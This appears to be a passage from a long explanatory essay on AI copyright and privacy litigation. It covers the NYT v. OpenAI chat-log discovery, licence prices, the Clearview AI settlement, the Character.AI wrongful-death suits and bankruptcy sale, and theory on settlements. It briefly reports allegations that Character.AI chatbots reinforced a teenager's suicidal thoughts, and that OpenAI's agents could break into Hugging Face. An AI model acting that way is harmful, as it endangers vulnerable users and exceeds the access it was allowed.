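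On fair use, OpenAI relies on the 2025 rulings in favor of Anthropic and Meta. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times answers that the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their books. The publishers also say the copying served the same purpose as the originals, delivering news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they also point out that the defendants' own experts admitted the models did not need news articles to work well. OpenAI says the publishers are confusing training with a separate feature that lets ChatGPT look up current articles on the web.

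The US government has sided with OpenAI. In a footnote to its brief, the United States (2026) explained that for simplicity it would mention only the Times and OpenAI, although its arguments applied equally to the book authors and publishers. Judge Stein has also accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the Association of American Publishers among those supporting the plaintiffs, and library associations and Authors Alliance among those supporting OpenAI. Some authors therefore have an organisation arguing against the publishers. Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use by early December 2026, and any trial would be in 2027.

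### What licences pay

Other large publishers have sold licences, but only a few of the sums have become public. OpenAI named more than 20 publications as partners by the end of 2024, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Vox Media, though its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives no prices.

| Publisher | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal | OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
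| Dotdash Meredith, a magazine group | OpenAI (2024) | At least $16 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Wiley, an academic publisher | Not named (2024) | $44 million from two deals |
| HarperCollins, a book publisher | Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a book for three years |

The companies did not announce most of these prices. The Wall Street Journal reported the figures for News Corp and the Times, and the trade press worked out Dotdash Meredith's from its parent company's results. Wiley disclosed its total. An author revealed HarperCollins' price by publishing the offer he had received.

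The Amazon licence probably brings in more than the Times spends on its AI lawsuits, which cost about $15 million a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The Times can therefore wait for a ruling while Amazon's money comes in, whereas a publisher without a licence has to pay for a suit out of its ordinary income.

Small newsrooms have more often received grants than licences. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million, and up to $5 million more in credits for its products, to the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. OpenAI also works with the Lenfest Institute, which also supports local journalism. A grant may help a local paper more than a licence would, since the paper's articles may be a tiny share of the training data. But OpenAI decides who gets a grant and for what, and when the money runs out, the newsroom has no established price for its work to cite.

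### What reporters and freelancers receive

Staff reporters generally have no legal right to a share of licence income, so they depend on their union or their employer's generosity. Unions at The Atlantic and Vox Media complained in 2024 that management had signed with OpenAI without consulting them. In France, Le Monde agreed to pass a quarter of its income from AI deals to its journalists. If the Times shared a quarter of $20 million a year from Amazon equally among 2,000 journalists, each would receive $2,500 a year.

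Freelancers' shares depend on their contracts. After the Supreme Court ruled for freelance writers in 2001, many publishers began to demand all rights in an article, and a writer who agreed has nothing left to license. A writer who kept those rights is better placed in theory, because her publisher has no right to license her article to an AI company. But she would have to discover that the licence covered her article and then challenge a publisher she may want to write for again.

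Book authors sometimes have more say. HarperCollins asked authors for permission and offered them half the fee, which came to $2,500 for three years. Wiley gave its authors no way to opt out but said it would pay them royalties under their contracts.

### Raw Story and The Intercept

Raw Story and its sister site AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) notes that they sued only over the alleged removal of authors' names, titles and copyright notices from their articles, not over copying. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids deliberately removing such details when the person doing so knows or should know that it will help or hide infringement.

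Bringing a DMCA claim made sense for a small publisher. News sites that post dozens of articles a day have rarely registered them, and before July 2024 the Copyright Office had no simple way to register a news website's updates in bulk. The DMCA claim does not require registration, and it carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so a thousand unregistered articles could be worth at least $2.5 million.

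Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit on 7 November 2024 because she did not think the publishers had suffered the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a claim. She saw no injury in the mere absence of bylines from OpenAI's private files, and she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat one of their articles. In her view, their real grievance was that OpenAI had used their work without paying. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* reported that she let them propose a revised complaint but was "skeptical" that it would succeed. She later rejected the one they proposed.

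The Intercept, a non-profit newsroom, had brought almost the same claim in the same courthouse. Judge Jed Rakoff let the case continue against OpenAI but dismissed it against Microsoft. He thought that removing copyright details caused the same kind of harm that copyright suits have long addressed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). According to the court opinion published by FindLaw, The Intercept alleged that OpenAI used two programs to extract text from web pages. Only one could capture authors and titles, and OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that function so that the two programs' results would match.

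Two small publishers with similar claims got opposite results, depending on the judge. When the cases were combined, Raw Story and AlterNet told Judge Stein that they were the only group shut out and asked to amend their complaint to match the ones that had survived. He refused, and they appealed in July 2025.

On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit voted two to one to revive the suit and ordered the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Judge Richard Wesley wrote that they had plausibly described an injury, because OpenAI made unauthorised copies of the articles when it removed their copyright details. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left those details in place, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. The court left open whether removing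 the details is an injury in itself.

Raw Story (2026) called the ruling a victory for independent journalism. The ruling gives other small publishers in New York a way to sue without registering their work, but Raw Story is now well behind the larger plaintiffs. It must file a new complaint while they wait for a decision on evidence they spent years gathering. If Judge Stein finds in that decision that OpenAI's training was fair use, Raw Story could also lose, on a question argued by the Times's lawyers. Judge Chhabria rejected a similar DMCA claim against Meta because he had found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the missing copyright details to conceal.

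### The chats that the publishers wanted

ChatGPT's users were not parties to any of these suits, but their conversations became some of the main evidence. The news publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles and whether people used it instead of reading the news. OpenAI had the records needed to answer both questions.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts required it to keep no data, but ordinary users had no such contracts.

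Two users asked to join the case to object to the order requiring OpenAI to keep users' chats. Judge Wang rejected the first request because the user had filed it for his company without a lawyer, which federal courts do not allow. The second user, Aidan Hunt, said he sometimes gave ChatGPT sensitive information and had learned of the order from an online forum. He asked the judge to withdraw it or at least exempt anonymous chats and chats about topics such as health. She refused because she found that his concerns were not part of the copyright dispute, and she rejected his description of the order as mass surveillance. OpenAI's objection also failed. Its duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

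OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025. The National Law Review reports that the publishers requested 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted, but in October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million for their works and hand over only the matches.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample of 20 million conversations, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider. OpenAI then relied on its appeal to Judge Stein, in which it had argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims (OpenAI, 2025). By that figure, fewer than 2,000 would be relevant.

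The publishers reasonably answered that conversations without their articles still show what people use ChatGPT for, which bears on whether it replaces a newspaper, and that a court cannot tell whether copying is rare from a file that contains only copies. OpenAI later used the full sample itself. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), and OpenAI cites this as proof that copying in output is very rare. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions. The rate may have been higher before OpenAI installed a filter to block such output. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from that earlier period, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP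 Suit* (2026).

Judge Stein upheld the order requiring OpenAI to produce the 20 million chats on 5 January 2026. He thought users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the three protections he relied on: the limited sample size, the removal of personal details and a court order restricting who could see the chats.

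Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked the users or told them their chats were in the sample. Removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of someone who described an illness or a divorce in detail. Members of a class in a copyright settlement get notice and a chance to object, but the law does not require either for people whose data is evidence in someone else's lawsuit.

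After the two users failed, OpenAI did most of the arguing for users' privacy. It argued capably, and it proposed the smaller sample and the removal of personal details. But it also wanted to keep evidence of possible infringement from its opponents, and it used the dispute to criticise the Times in public. Its interests directly conflicted with its users' over data collection. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". OpenAI had no reason to make that argument to the judge, so users who wanted it made needed their own lawyer. Judge Wang could have appointed one for them.

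### The publishers' suit against Meta

On 5 May 2026 five publishers and one author filed a proposed class action in New York against Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The publishers are Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill, and the author is the novelist Scott Turow, who is suing together with his company. They allege that Meta downloaded millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites to train its Llama models, and that it removed copyright details (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Meta spokesperson replied that courts had "rightly found" that AI training can be fair use (Claims Journal, 2026).

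The 2025 fair use ruling for Meta bound only the thirteen authors who brought that case. Large publishers have the sales records and money to supply the evidence of market harm that those authors lacked. The Next Web's *Five major publishers are suing Meta over Llama* (2026) presents the new suit as the stronger case that the ruling invited. An individual novelist could benefit a good deal from having the publishers as allies.

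The proposed class covers other copyright owners in a similar position, so it would include many authors. The named plaintiffs in the Anthropic case were all writers, but in this case publishers outnumber authors five to one. Turow is a lawyer and a former president of the Authors Guild, so he is unlikely to be a passive plaintiff. But an imprint of Hachette, another plaintiff, published his recent novels, and a bestselling novelist has more bargaining power with a publisher than most writers do.

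A judge would have to consider these relationships before certifying the class. Authors and publishers both gain from a larger settlement, and the same lawyers can represent both in proving that Meta infringed. Their interests conflict when the money is divided. The Anthropic settlement's equal split did not apply to textbooks, and three of the five publishers suing Meta specialise in educational or scholarly work. If the negotiators set a default share for textbook authors, those authors would need a lawyer who did not also represent McGraw Hill.

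Academics who write journal articles may get nothing from a settlement. They usually sign their copyright, or an exclusive licence, over to a publisher such as Elsevier and receive no royalties. An author who did so would probably be outside the class, so the publisher would receive the whole payment for her article. She could not object, even if she would have preferred to let Meta use it for free.

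## Settlements outside copyright: Clearview AI's face database and chatbot deaths

The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so if a company copies the picture, the photographer may have a copyright claim but the person in it usually doesn't. Parents whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot usually have no copyright claim either. They and the people in the photographs have to rely on privacy, consumer or injury law, which differs from state to state.

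### A claim that came from Illinois

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. From 2017 the company copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and used software to turn each face into a numerical description of its shape. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The database held about ten billion images in October 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Most customers were police forces, but private companies such as the department store chain Macy's also used the search engine.

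The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, and people in several states filed class actions. Eleven of these cases ended up before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. The plaintiffs' strongest claim was under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting her fingerprints or the geometry of her face, and forbids it to sell or profit from that data. She can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, without proving any loss. Unlike an author seeking statutory damages for copyright infringement, she need not have registered anything. She can also ask for an injunction ordering the company to stop.

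Residents of California, New York and Virginia had weaker claims, mostly under laws against using someone's name or picture commercially without consent. No court had yet entered a judgment under those laws in a face recognition case. Everyone else in the country could only argue that Clearview had enriched itself unfairly and should hand over the gains, or ask the court to declare its conduct unlawful. The strength of a person's claim therefore depended mainly on where they had lived, even though Clearview had treated all the faces the same way.

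### Why Clearview could not pay

If one million Illinois residents were in the database, Clearview would owe them $1 billion at $1,000 each. That is more than four times the $225 million that the class's lawyers estimated the company was worth in January 2024.

The two sides began settlement talks in 2022 with Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, as mediator. The class wanted a large payment, and Clearview said it couldn't make one. It depended on investors and on government contracts that had dried up during the litigation. Some of its lenders had a security interest in its technology, so in a bankruptcy they would collect before the class did. Andersen saw the company's financial records and doubted it could afford to finish a trial, let alone pay a judgment.

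The Illinois claim may have been as strong legally as the authors' piracy claim against Anthropic, but Clearview had few assets to pay a settlement with. When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of the company's value instead of cash.

### A payment tied to 23 per cent of the company

Class members would not have become shareholders under the deal. They would have received a right to a payment equal to a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, fixed as of September 2023 and shrinking if new investors diluted the founders' shares. Any of four events could turn that right into money:

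- Clearview offers its shares to the public.
- Clearview merges or sells itself.
- The settlement master, a retired judge named Sidney Schenkier who acts for the class, sells the right to someone else.
- Schenkier demands 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since final approval, which he must do by 30 September 2027.

Judge Coleman valued the stake at $51.75 million, which is 23 per cent of $225 million. The lawyers would take 39.1 per cent, leaving about $31.5 million before awards of up to $1,500 to each of the four named plaintiffs. Each claimant from Illinois would receive ten shares of the remaining money, those from California, New York or Virginia five each, and those from anywhere else one each.

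The settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The results depend heavily on how those claims divided among the states, so the table uses two assumptions. In the first, claims follow population, with 4 per cent from Illinois and 20 per cent from the other three favoured states. In the second, 30 per cent come from Illinois, where people had the most to gain, and 20 per cent from the other three.

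| Valid claims | Assumed share from Illinois | Payment in Illinois | Payment in California, New York or Virginia | Payment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 4 per cent | $2,245 | $1,122 | $224 |
| 125,000 | 4 per cent | $1,167 | $584 | $117 |
| 65,000 | 30 per cent | $1,077 | $539 | $108 |
| 125,000 | 30 per cent | $560 | $280 | $56 |

These payments look substantial only because so few people were expected to claim. Even 125,000 claims would mean that only about one American adult in 2,000 had claimed. If 100 million people had claimed, each would have received about 32 cents on average. In the Anthropic settlement, by contrast, claims covered nine in ten of the listed books, at about $3,127 a book.

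Part of the difference is how people were notified. Clearview had billions of faces but did not know whose they were, so the administrator could not write to class members directly. It bought online advertisements and sponsored search results, which it estimated had reached 70 per cent of American adults. Banner advertisements are weak notice because readers have to guess that their own faces are involved. Only 1,008 people asked to leave the class. The rest would have given up their claims whether or not they had seen the advertisements.

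The $51.75 million was also based on an estimate of a private company's value, rather than cash. If Clearview never sold itself or its shares, and nobody bought the class's right, only the revenue option would remain. To yield $51.75 million that way, Clearview would need about $304 million of revenue in the two and a half years before the deadline, which is more than the company's estimated value. With a hypothetical revenue of $20 million a year, the class would get $8.5 million, or about $5.2 million after the lawyers' share. The average claimant would then receive between $41 and $80.

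### The objections

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, two class members from outside the four favoured states, objected with help from lawyers at Public Citizen, a consumer group. They argued that the deal paid people for an invasion of privacy by giving them a financial interest in its expansion, since each claimant would receive more if Clearview sold more searches. Another class member, identified as Lee, wrote that she did not care if the company went bankrupt and wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped".

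Twenty-two state attorneys general and the attorney general of the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024) quotes them as finding "severe flaws" in it. They complained that it did nothing to limit Clearview's conduct, that nobody knew what the stake was worth, and that owning 23 per cent would not "redirect the company's moral compass". But they said they did not want to stop the police from using the database.

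Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She thought the choice was between a stake in Clearview and winning at trial with nothing to collect. She also reasoned that only the Illinois law dealt directly with face data, and that it could not support a nationwide order limiting Clearview's conduct. An earlier settlement had already won most of what that law could offer. She left it to legislatures to decide whether companies should be allowed to build such databases. By then Clearview let residents of twelve states ask to be removed from its search results, mostly because those states had passed privacy laws.

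Her reasoning shows why the class probably could not have won a nationwide injunction at trial. It is a weaker reason for leaving one out of a settlement, because a defendant can agree to more than a court would order. Clearview would never have agreed to close its business, but it already ran a removal system in twelve states, and opening that system to everyone might have been a realistic request. On appeal, the states asked for that as a minimum, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

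### Nobody spoke for the other 46 states

The appeals court in Chicago threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 because of the split of ten shares, five shares and one. In *In re Clearview AI*, Judge David Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with paying a class in equity or leaving out an injunction. He also gave little weight to the objection about profiting from Clearview's growth, because the objectors had not identified any statute that the company was clearly breaking.

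Every named plaintiff who supported the deal came from one of the four favoured states, and no lawyer represented only people from the rest of the country. The case resembles the freelance writers' settlement, which Hamilton cited. In that settlement, nobody had negotiated for writers who owned only unregistered articles. Hamilton thought lower payments for people outside the four states might well be fair, since their claims were weaker, but he could not tell whether one share was the right amount when nobody had argued for two.

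With 125,000 claims spread according to population, a second share would have raised the payment outside the four states from $117 to $173 and cut the Illinois payment from $1,167 to $863. A lawyer for people outside the four states would have had a reason to ask for that share. She might also have preferred to ask for a right to leave the database, which could have been worth more than another $56 to clients with so little cash at stake.

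Hamilton also noted that all eight original named plaintiffs had refused to support the deal, and that the lead lawyers had replaced them with four who did. The lawyers attributed this to disagreements over strategy with the eight plaintiffs' own attorneys, some of whom wanted only an injunction while others were willing to bankrupt Clearview. That may be true, but the class in the Pella window case had also lost named plaintiffs who opposed a settlement, and Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag". He told the trial court to examine it if the parties reached a new deal, and to look at Clearview's revenue before approving another cash option.

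No new deal had become public by early December 2026. The class's bargaining position has also weakened. In April 2026 the same appeals court held that a 2024 amendment to the Illinois law applies to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A person can now recover only once, however many times a company scanned her. Someone with 20 scanned photographs could previously have argued for $20,000 at the lower rate and can now ask for $1,000. The change may make little difference for Clearview, since it could not have paid either sum to a million people.

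### What the civil liberties group got instead

The earlier settlement that Judge Coleman mentioned belonged to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. The ACLU wanted limits on the company's conduct and did not ask for damages, so the public received no money when the two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview instead accepted three restrictions:

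- It may never again give private companies or individuals access to the database, anywhere in the country, unless it complies with the Illinois law.
- It could not give access to state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years.
- It had to let Illinois residents block search results that show their faces.

The ACLU settlement was probably worth more to most Americans than a cheque for $117. It stops shops, landlords and stalkers from buying searches of their faces. It also protects people who have never heard of Illinois law, and nobody had to fill in a form to benefit. Because the ACLU's suit was not a class action, other people kept their own claims for money.

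Under the settlement, police outside Illinois could still use the database, and the five-year ban inside the state expires in May 2027. An Illinois resident who wants to be excluded from the search results must first send Clearview a photograph of herself. The settlement also weakened the class's position by removing the strongest argument for an injunction before the class had finished negotiating.

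An organisation that wants to change a company's conduct can settle for no payment, but a class lawyer who works for a share of the fund can hardly afford to. A defendant short of money will also find it easier to offer restrictions than cash. Neither Clearview settlement helps people whom the police arrest because the software misidentified them. Judge Coleman noted the ACLU's warning that face recognition misidentifies Black people more often than white people, but also that the technology has helped to clear people who were wrongly accused.

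### The families who sued Character.AI

A family's claim over a death is large enough to interest a lawyer without being pooled with other people's claims. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The defendants were the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had since rehired both men.

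In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, with Google still a defendant. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred claims over what a chatbot writes. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. Garcia still had to prove that the app had caused her son's death, which would have been the hardest part of a trial.

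A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with all the defendants, and ABC 17 News reported that those defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) described the agreements as settlements in principle that still needed final terms and court approval. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the deal or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

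The filings included no figures, so outsiders don't know how much the families received or how much of it came from Google. They also don't know whether either company promised to change a product. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center, said they would keep working together on young people's safety, but other parents can't enforce a joint statement.

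Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the record labels' confidential deals, because a bereaved family may want to keep a child's last conversations out of the newspapers. Garcia had already done a lot for other parents by bringing the case and winning the first ruling. It would be unreasonable to expect her to spend several more years in court, and risk losing, so that strangers could have a verdict.

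### Who is left after the families settle

Most young people harmed by chatbots did not die, and their claims are much harder to bring. A teenager may have become isolated and depressed after a year of talking to a character about self-harm. Her parents would need expert witnesses to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in her life, and the award might not cover the cost. A class action would not help much, because each user had different conversations and suffered a different injury.

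States can fill some of this gap. An attorney general can sue a company on behalf of the state's residents for breaking consumer protection law, without certifying a class or finding a named plaintiff, and can ask for penalties and an order that changes the product. Vermont's first attempt to sue Clearview failed, but the state sued again in April 2025 over photographs of Vermonters, including children (Vermont Attorney General, *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI*, 2025). In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards made it foreseeable that the company's AI agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Los Angeles Times reported.

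Several states opened investigations into Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and Kentucky filed its own complaint. Garcia's private settlement did not end the investigations or Kentucky's complaint.

A state represents its residents imperfectly, however. They get no notice of the suit and cannot opt out or object to a settlement in the way class members can. Penalties often go to the state rather than to the people harmed. An attorney general has a limited budget and usually has to win elections, so she may prefer a case about children to one about adults. Illinois, whose residents had the most money at stake in the Clearview deal, did not join the states that objected to it.

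### The bankruptcy and the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and began selling its business. Anyone who had not yet settled a claim against the company then had to join its other creditors, but could still sue Google. The five families had reached their agreements nine months earlier, when both companies could be expected to pay.

None of the families' suits had covered users' interest in their own data. Character.AI was selling the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores it had given to users it had flagged. In some of the chats, users had told "therapist" characters about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Yet the company's privacy policy had stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin,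 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court on 14 October that any sale would have to protect users. They pointed out that Character.AI's limits on what minors could do on the app were voluntary, so a buyer could undo them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions. In late November a group of 42 attorneys general formally objected. The first bidder was formed one day before Character.AI chose it, and Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that its contract did not require the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections. The states asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations from the sale.

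That bidder, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs, won the auction anyway. Its bid was worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The states had also objected to the Disney deal.

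The judge was due to decide on both sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). A bankruptcy judge has to consider how much creditors will recover, and a buyer may pay less for an app without its users' chat histories. Creditors therefore have a financial reason to want the chats included, and the teenagers who wrote them have only the attorneys general to argue against it.

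## How settlements shape the rules for later claimants

A settlement binds only the people it covers, and no later judge has to follow it. It still affects later claimants, because it ends a dispute that a judge might have decided, and the next claimant may learn how much was paid.

Very few of the AI disputes have produced a ruling. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 138 suits on 29 August 2026, compared with 47 on the blog's list a year earlier. The count is slightly high because it includes the musicians' union's contract claim against Warner and suits against Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new suits in November. If people sued at about the same rate in September and October, the total is now around 160.

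By July 2026, only three American trial judges had decided whether training an AI system on copyrighted work is fair use, according to a table by the law professor Contreras (2026). An appeals court has since reviewed one of those rulings. The question was still unsettled in early November, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

### Why some litigants care about the rule

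*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the law professor Marc Galanter, describes how settlements can tilt the law. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as an injured driver, from "repeat players", who have many similar cases, such as an insurance company.

Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, and a driver with a $50,000 claim has found an argument that would add $500 to the cost of each one. Losing that argument on appeal would cost the insurer $5 million a year, so it offers the driver $200,000 to settle, and she has good reason to accept. When another driver raises a weaker version of the argument, the insurer can fight the case, win and appeal if necessary. After some years the published rulings favour insurers, even though no judge was biased and the first driver was happy with her settlement.

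Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern quite well. It settled the claims it was losing, over its pirated library, and is still defending training in other cases. It was a defendant in more than a dozen of the suits on the August map.

But large copyright owners are repeat players too. Universal has sued Suno, Udio and Anthropic, and it can also choose which cases to settle. When both sides are repeat players, the rulings need not lean towards either. A novelist with one book is a one-shotter, whichever side she is on. Smaller claimants can become repeat players, as Ted Entertainment, the company behind a YouTube channel, has done by suing seven technology companies. Class action lawyers are also repeat players, because bringing these suits is their business.

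Owen Fiss, another law professor, objected to settlement more broadly in *Against Settlement* (1984). He thought judges should say what the law requires as well as resolve disputes, and a settlement resolves the dispute without saying what the law requires. He also doubted that settlements are as voluntary as they look. A poor claimant may accept too little because she needs the money now or can't pay for the evidence, and when lawyers settle on behalf of a group, it's often unclear who had authority to agree. The Clearview deal, whose lawyers replaced all eight original named plaintiffs, is the kind of settlement he was concerned about.

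Defenders of settlement reply that going to trial does a weak claimant little good, because it is expensive, takes years and may end in defeat. The writers in the Google Books case lost a settlement worth at least $60 a book and then lost the lawsuit. Megan Garcia had no duty to take the case over her son's death to trial for the benefit of later claimants.

Fiss had a partial answer. He did not oppose every settlement, and was most concerned with cases where the parties were very unequal or the public needed an authoritative ruling. The public seems to need one on whether AI training is fair use, but that leaves open who should pay for it. A novelist who turns down $3,000 to seek a ruling bears the whole risk, while every other author shares the benefit, which is the free-rider problem Olson described. It makes more sense to expect a ruling from litigants like the New York Times, which can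 pay for one and will have further articles to protect.

### The ruling nobody appealed

Judge Alsup's ruling that training on books was fair use never reached an appeals court. The authors could have appealed it after a trial, and Anthropic could have appealed his ruling on the pirated library, but the August 2025 settlement prevented both appeals.

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, but lawyers still cite it. OpenAI relies on the ruling in the authors' case in its own litigation in New York. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital civil liberties group, cited the ruling in a brief supporting Anthropic against a group of music publishers. Those publishers took no part in the authors' decision to give up the appeal.

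The settlement also left unresolved a disagreement between judges about pirated books. Two days after Alsup ruled, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. Fenwick points out that he did not accept that Meta's use of pirated books defeated its fair use defence. So Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion over books from pirate libraries, while Meta won on fair use after training on books from similar sources. An appeal in the Anthropic case might have settled the question for the western United States. Nobody had appealed the Meta ruling by July either, according to Contreras's table, because the case was still heading for trial on other issues.

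It's unclear whether the settlement hurt later authors, who had no say in it. If the appeals court had agreed with Alsup about training, its ruling would have bound trial judges across the western states. Because the case settled, an author there can still ask a new judge to disagree with Alsup, but she has lost the chance of a binding ruling in her favor.

### Three thousand dollars as a reference price

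Lawyers on both sides now have a public price to start from, the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay. Most prices in AI copyright disputes are secret, so people will probably apply this one to claims it does not fit.

The $3,000 figure came from an unusual case. Every book was registered in time for statutory damages, the court had already ruled against the defendant over its pirated library, and a trial date was close. An owner who registered late can't collect statutory damages, and an owner whose book a developer bought and scanned has no piracy claim. The $3,000 also paid to end past claims, including training claims that the judge had rejected, so it is a poor guide to what a future licence should cost.

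A reference price can also hold claims down. In a second suit against Anthropic, music publishers are seeking $3 billion over sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. The suit covers lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, so the claim is close to the legal maximum of $150,000 a song. At the reference price of $3,000, it would be worth about $60 million. Anthropic's lawyers can say that book authors with strong claims accepted a fiftieth of the maximum, and the publishers will answer that songs are different.

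Public prices matter most to people who can't claim statutory damages, because a court may measure their loss by the fee that a willing buyer and seller would have agreed. Published licence fees for drawings give an illustrator evidence of that fee, but knowing only that Getty and OpenAI have a confidential contract does not. The secrecy of most licences therefore hurts owners of unregistered works more than it hurts Universal, which knows the fees in its own licences.

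### How a licence becomes evidence

Licences can affect the law as well as prices. A copyright owner who can sell licences for AI training can argue, under the fourth fair use factor, that unlicensed training costs her those fees. Every licence that a record label or newspaper signs makes the argument more believable.

The standard objection is that the argument is circular. Suppose a teacher copies a poem for 30 pupils. The poet could in theory have charged 50 cents a copy, so the poet has lost $15. But the teacher owes that $15 only if the copying was unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide. If courts counted the fee for the disputed use as a loss, every unpaid copy would harm the market and the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes a Supreme Court warning about this from *Google v. Oracle* (2021).

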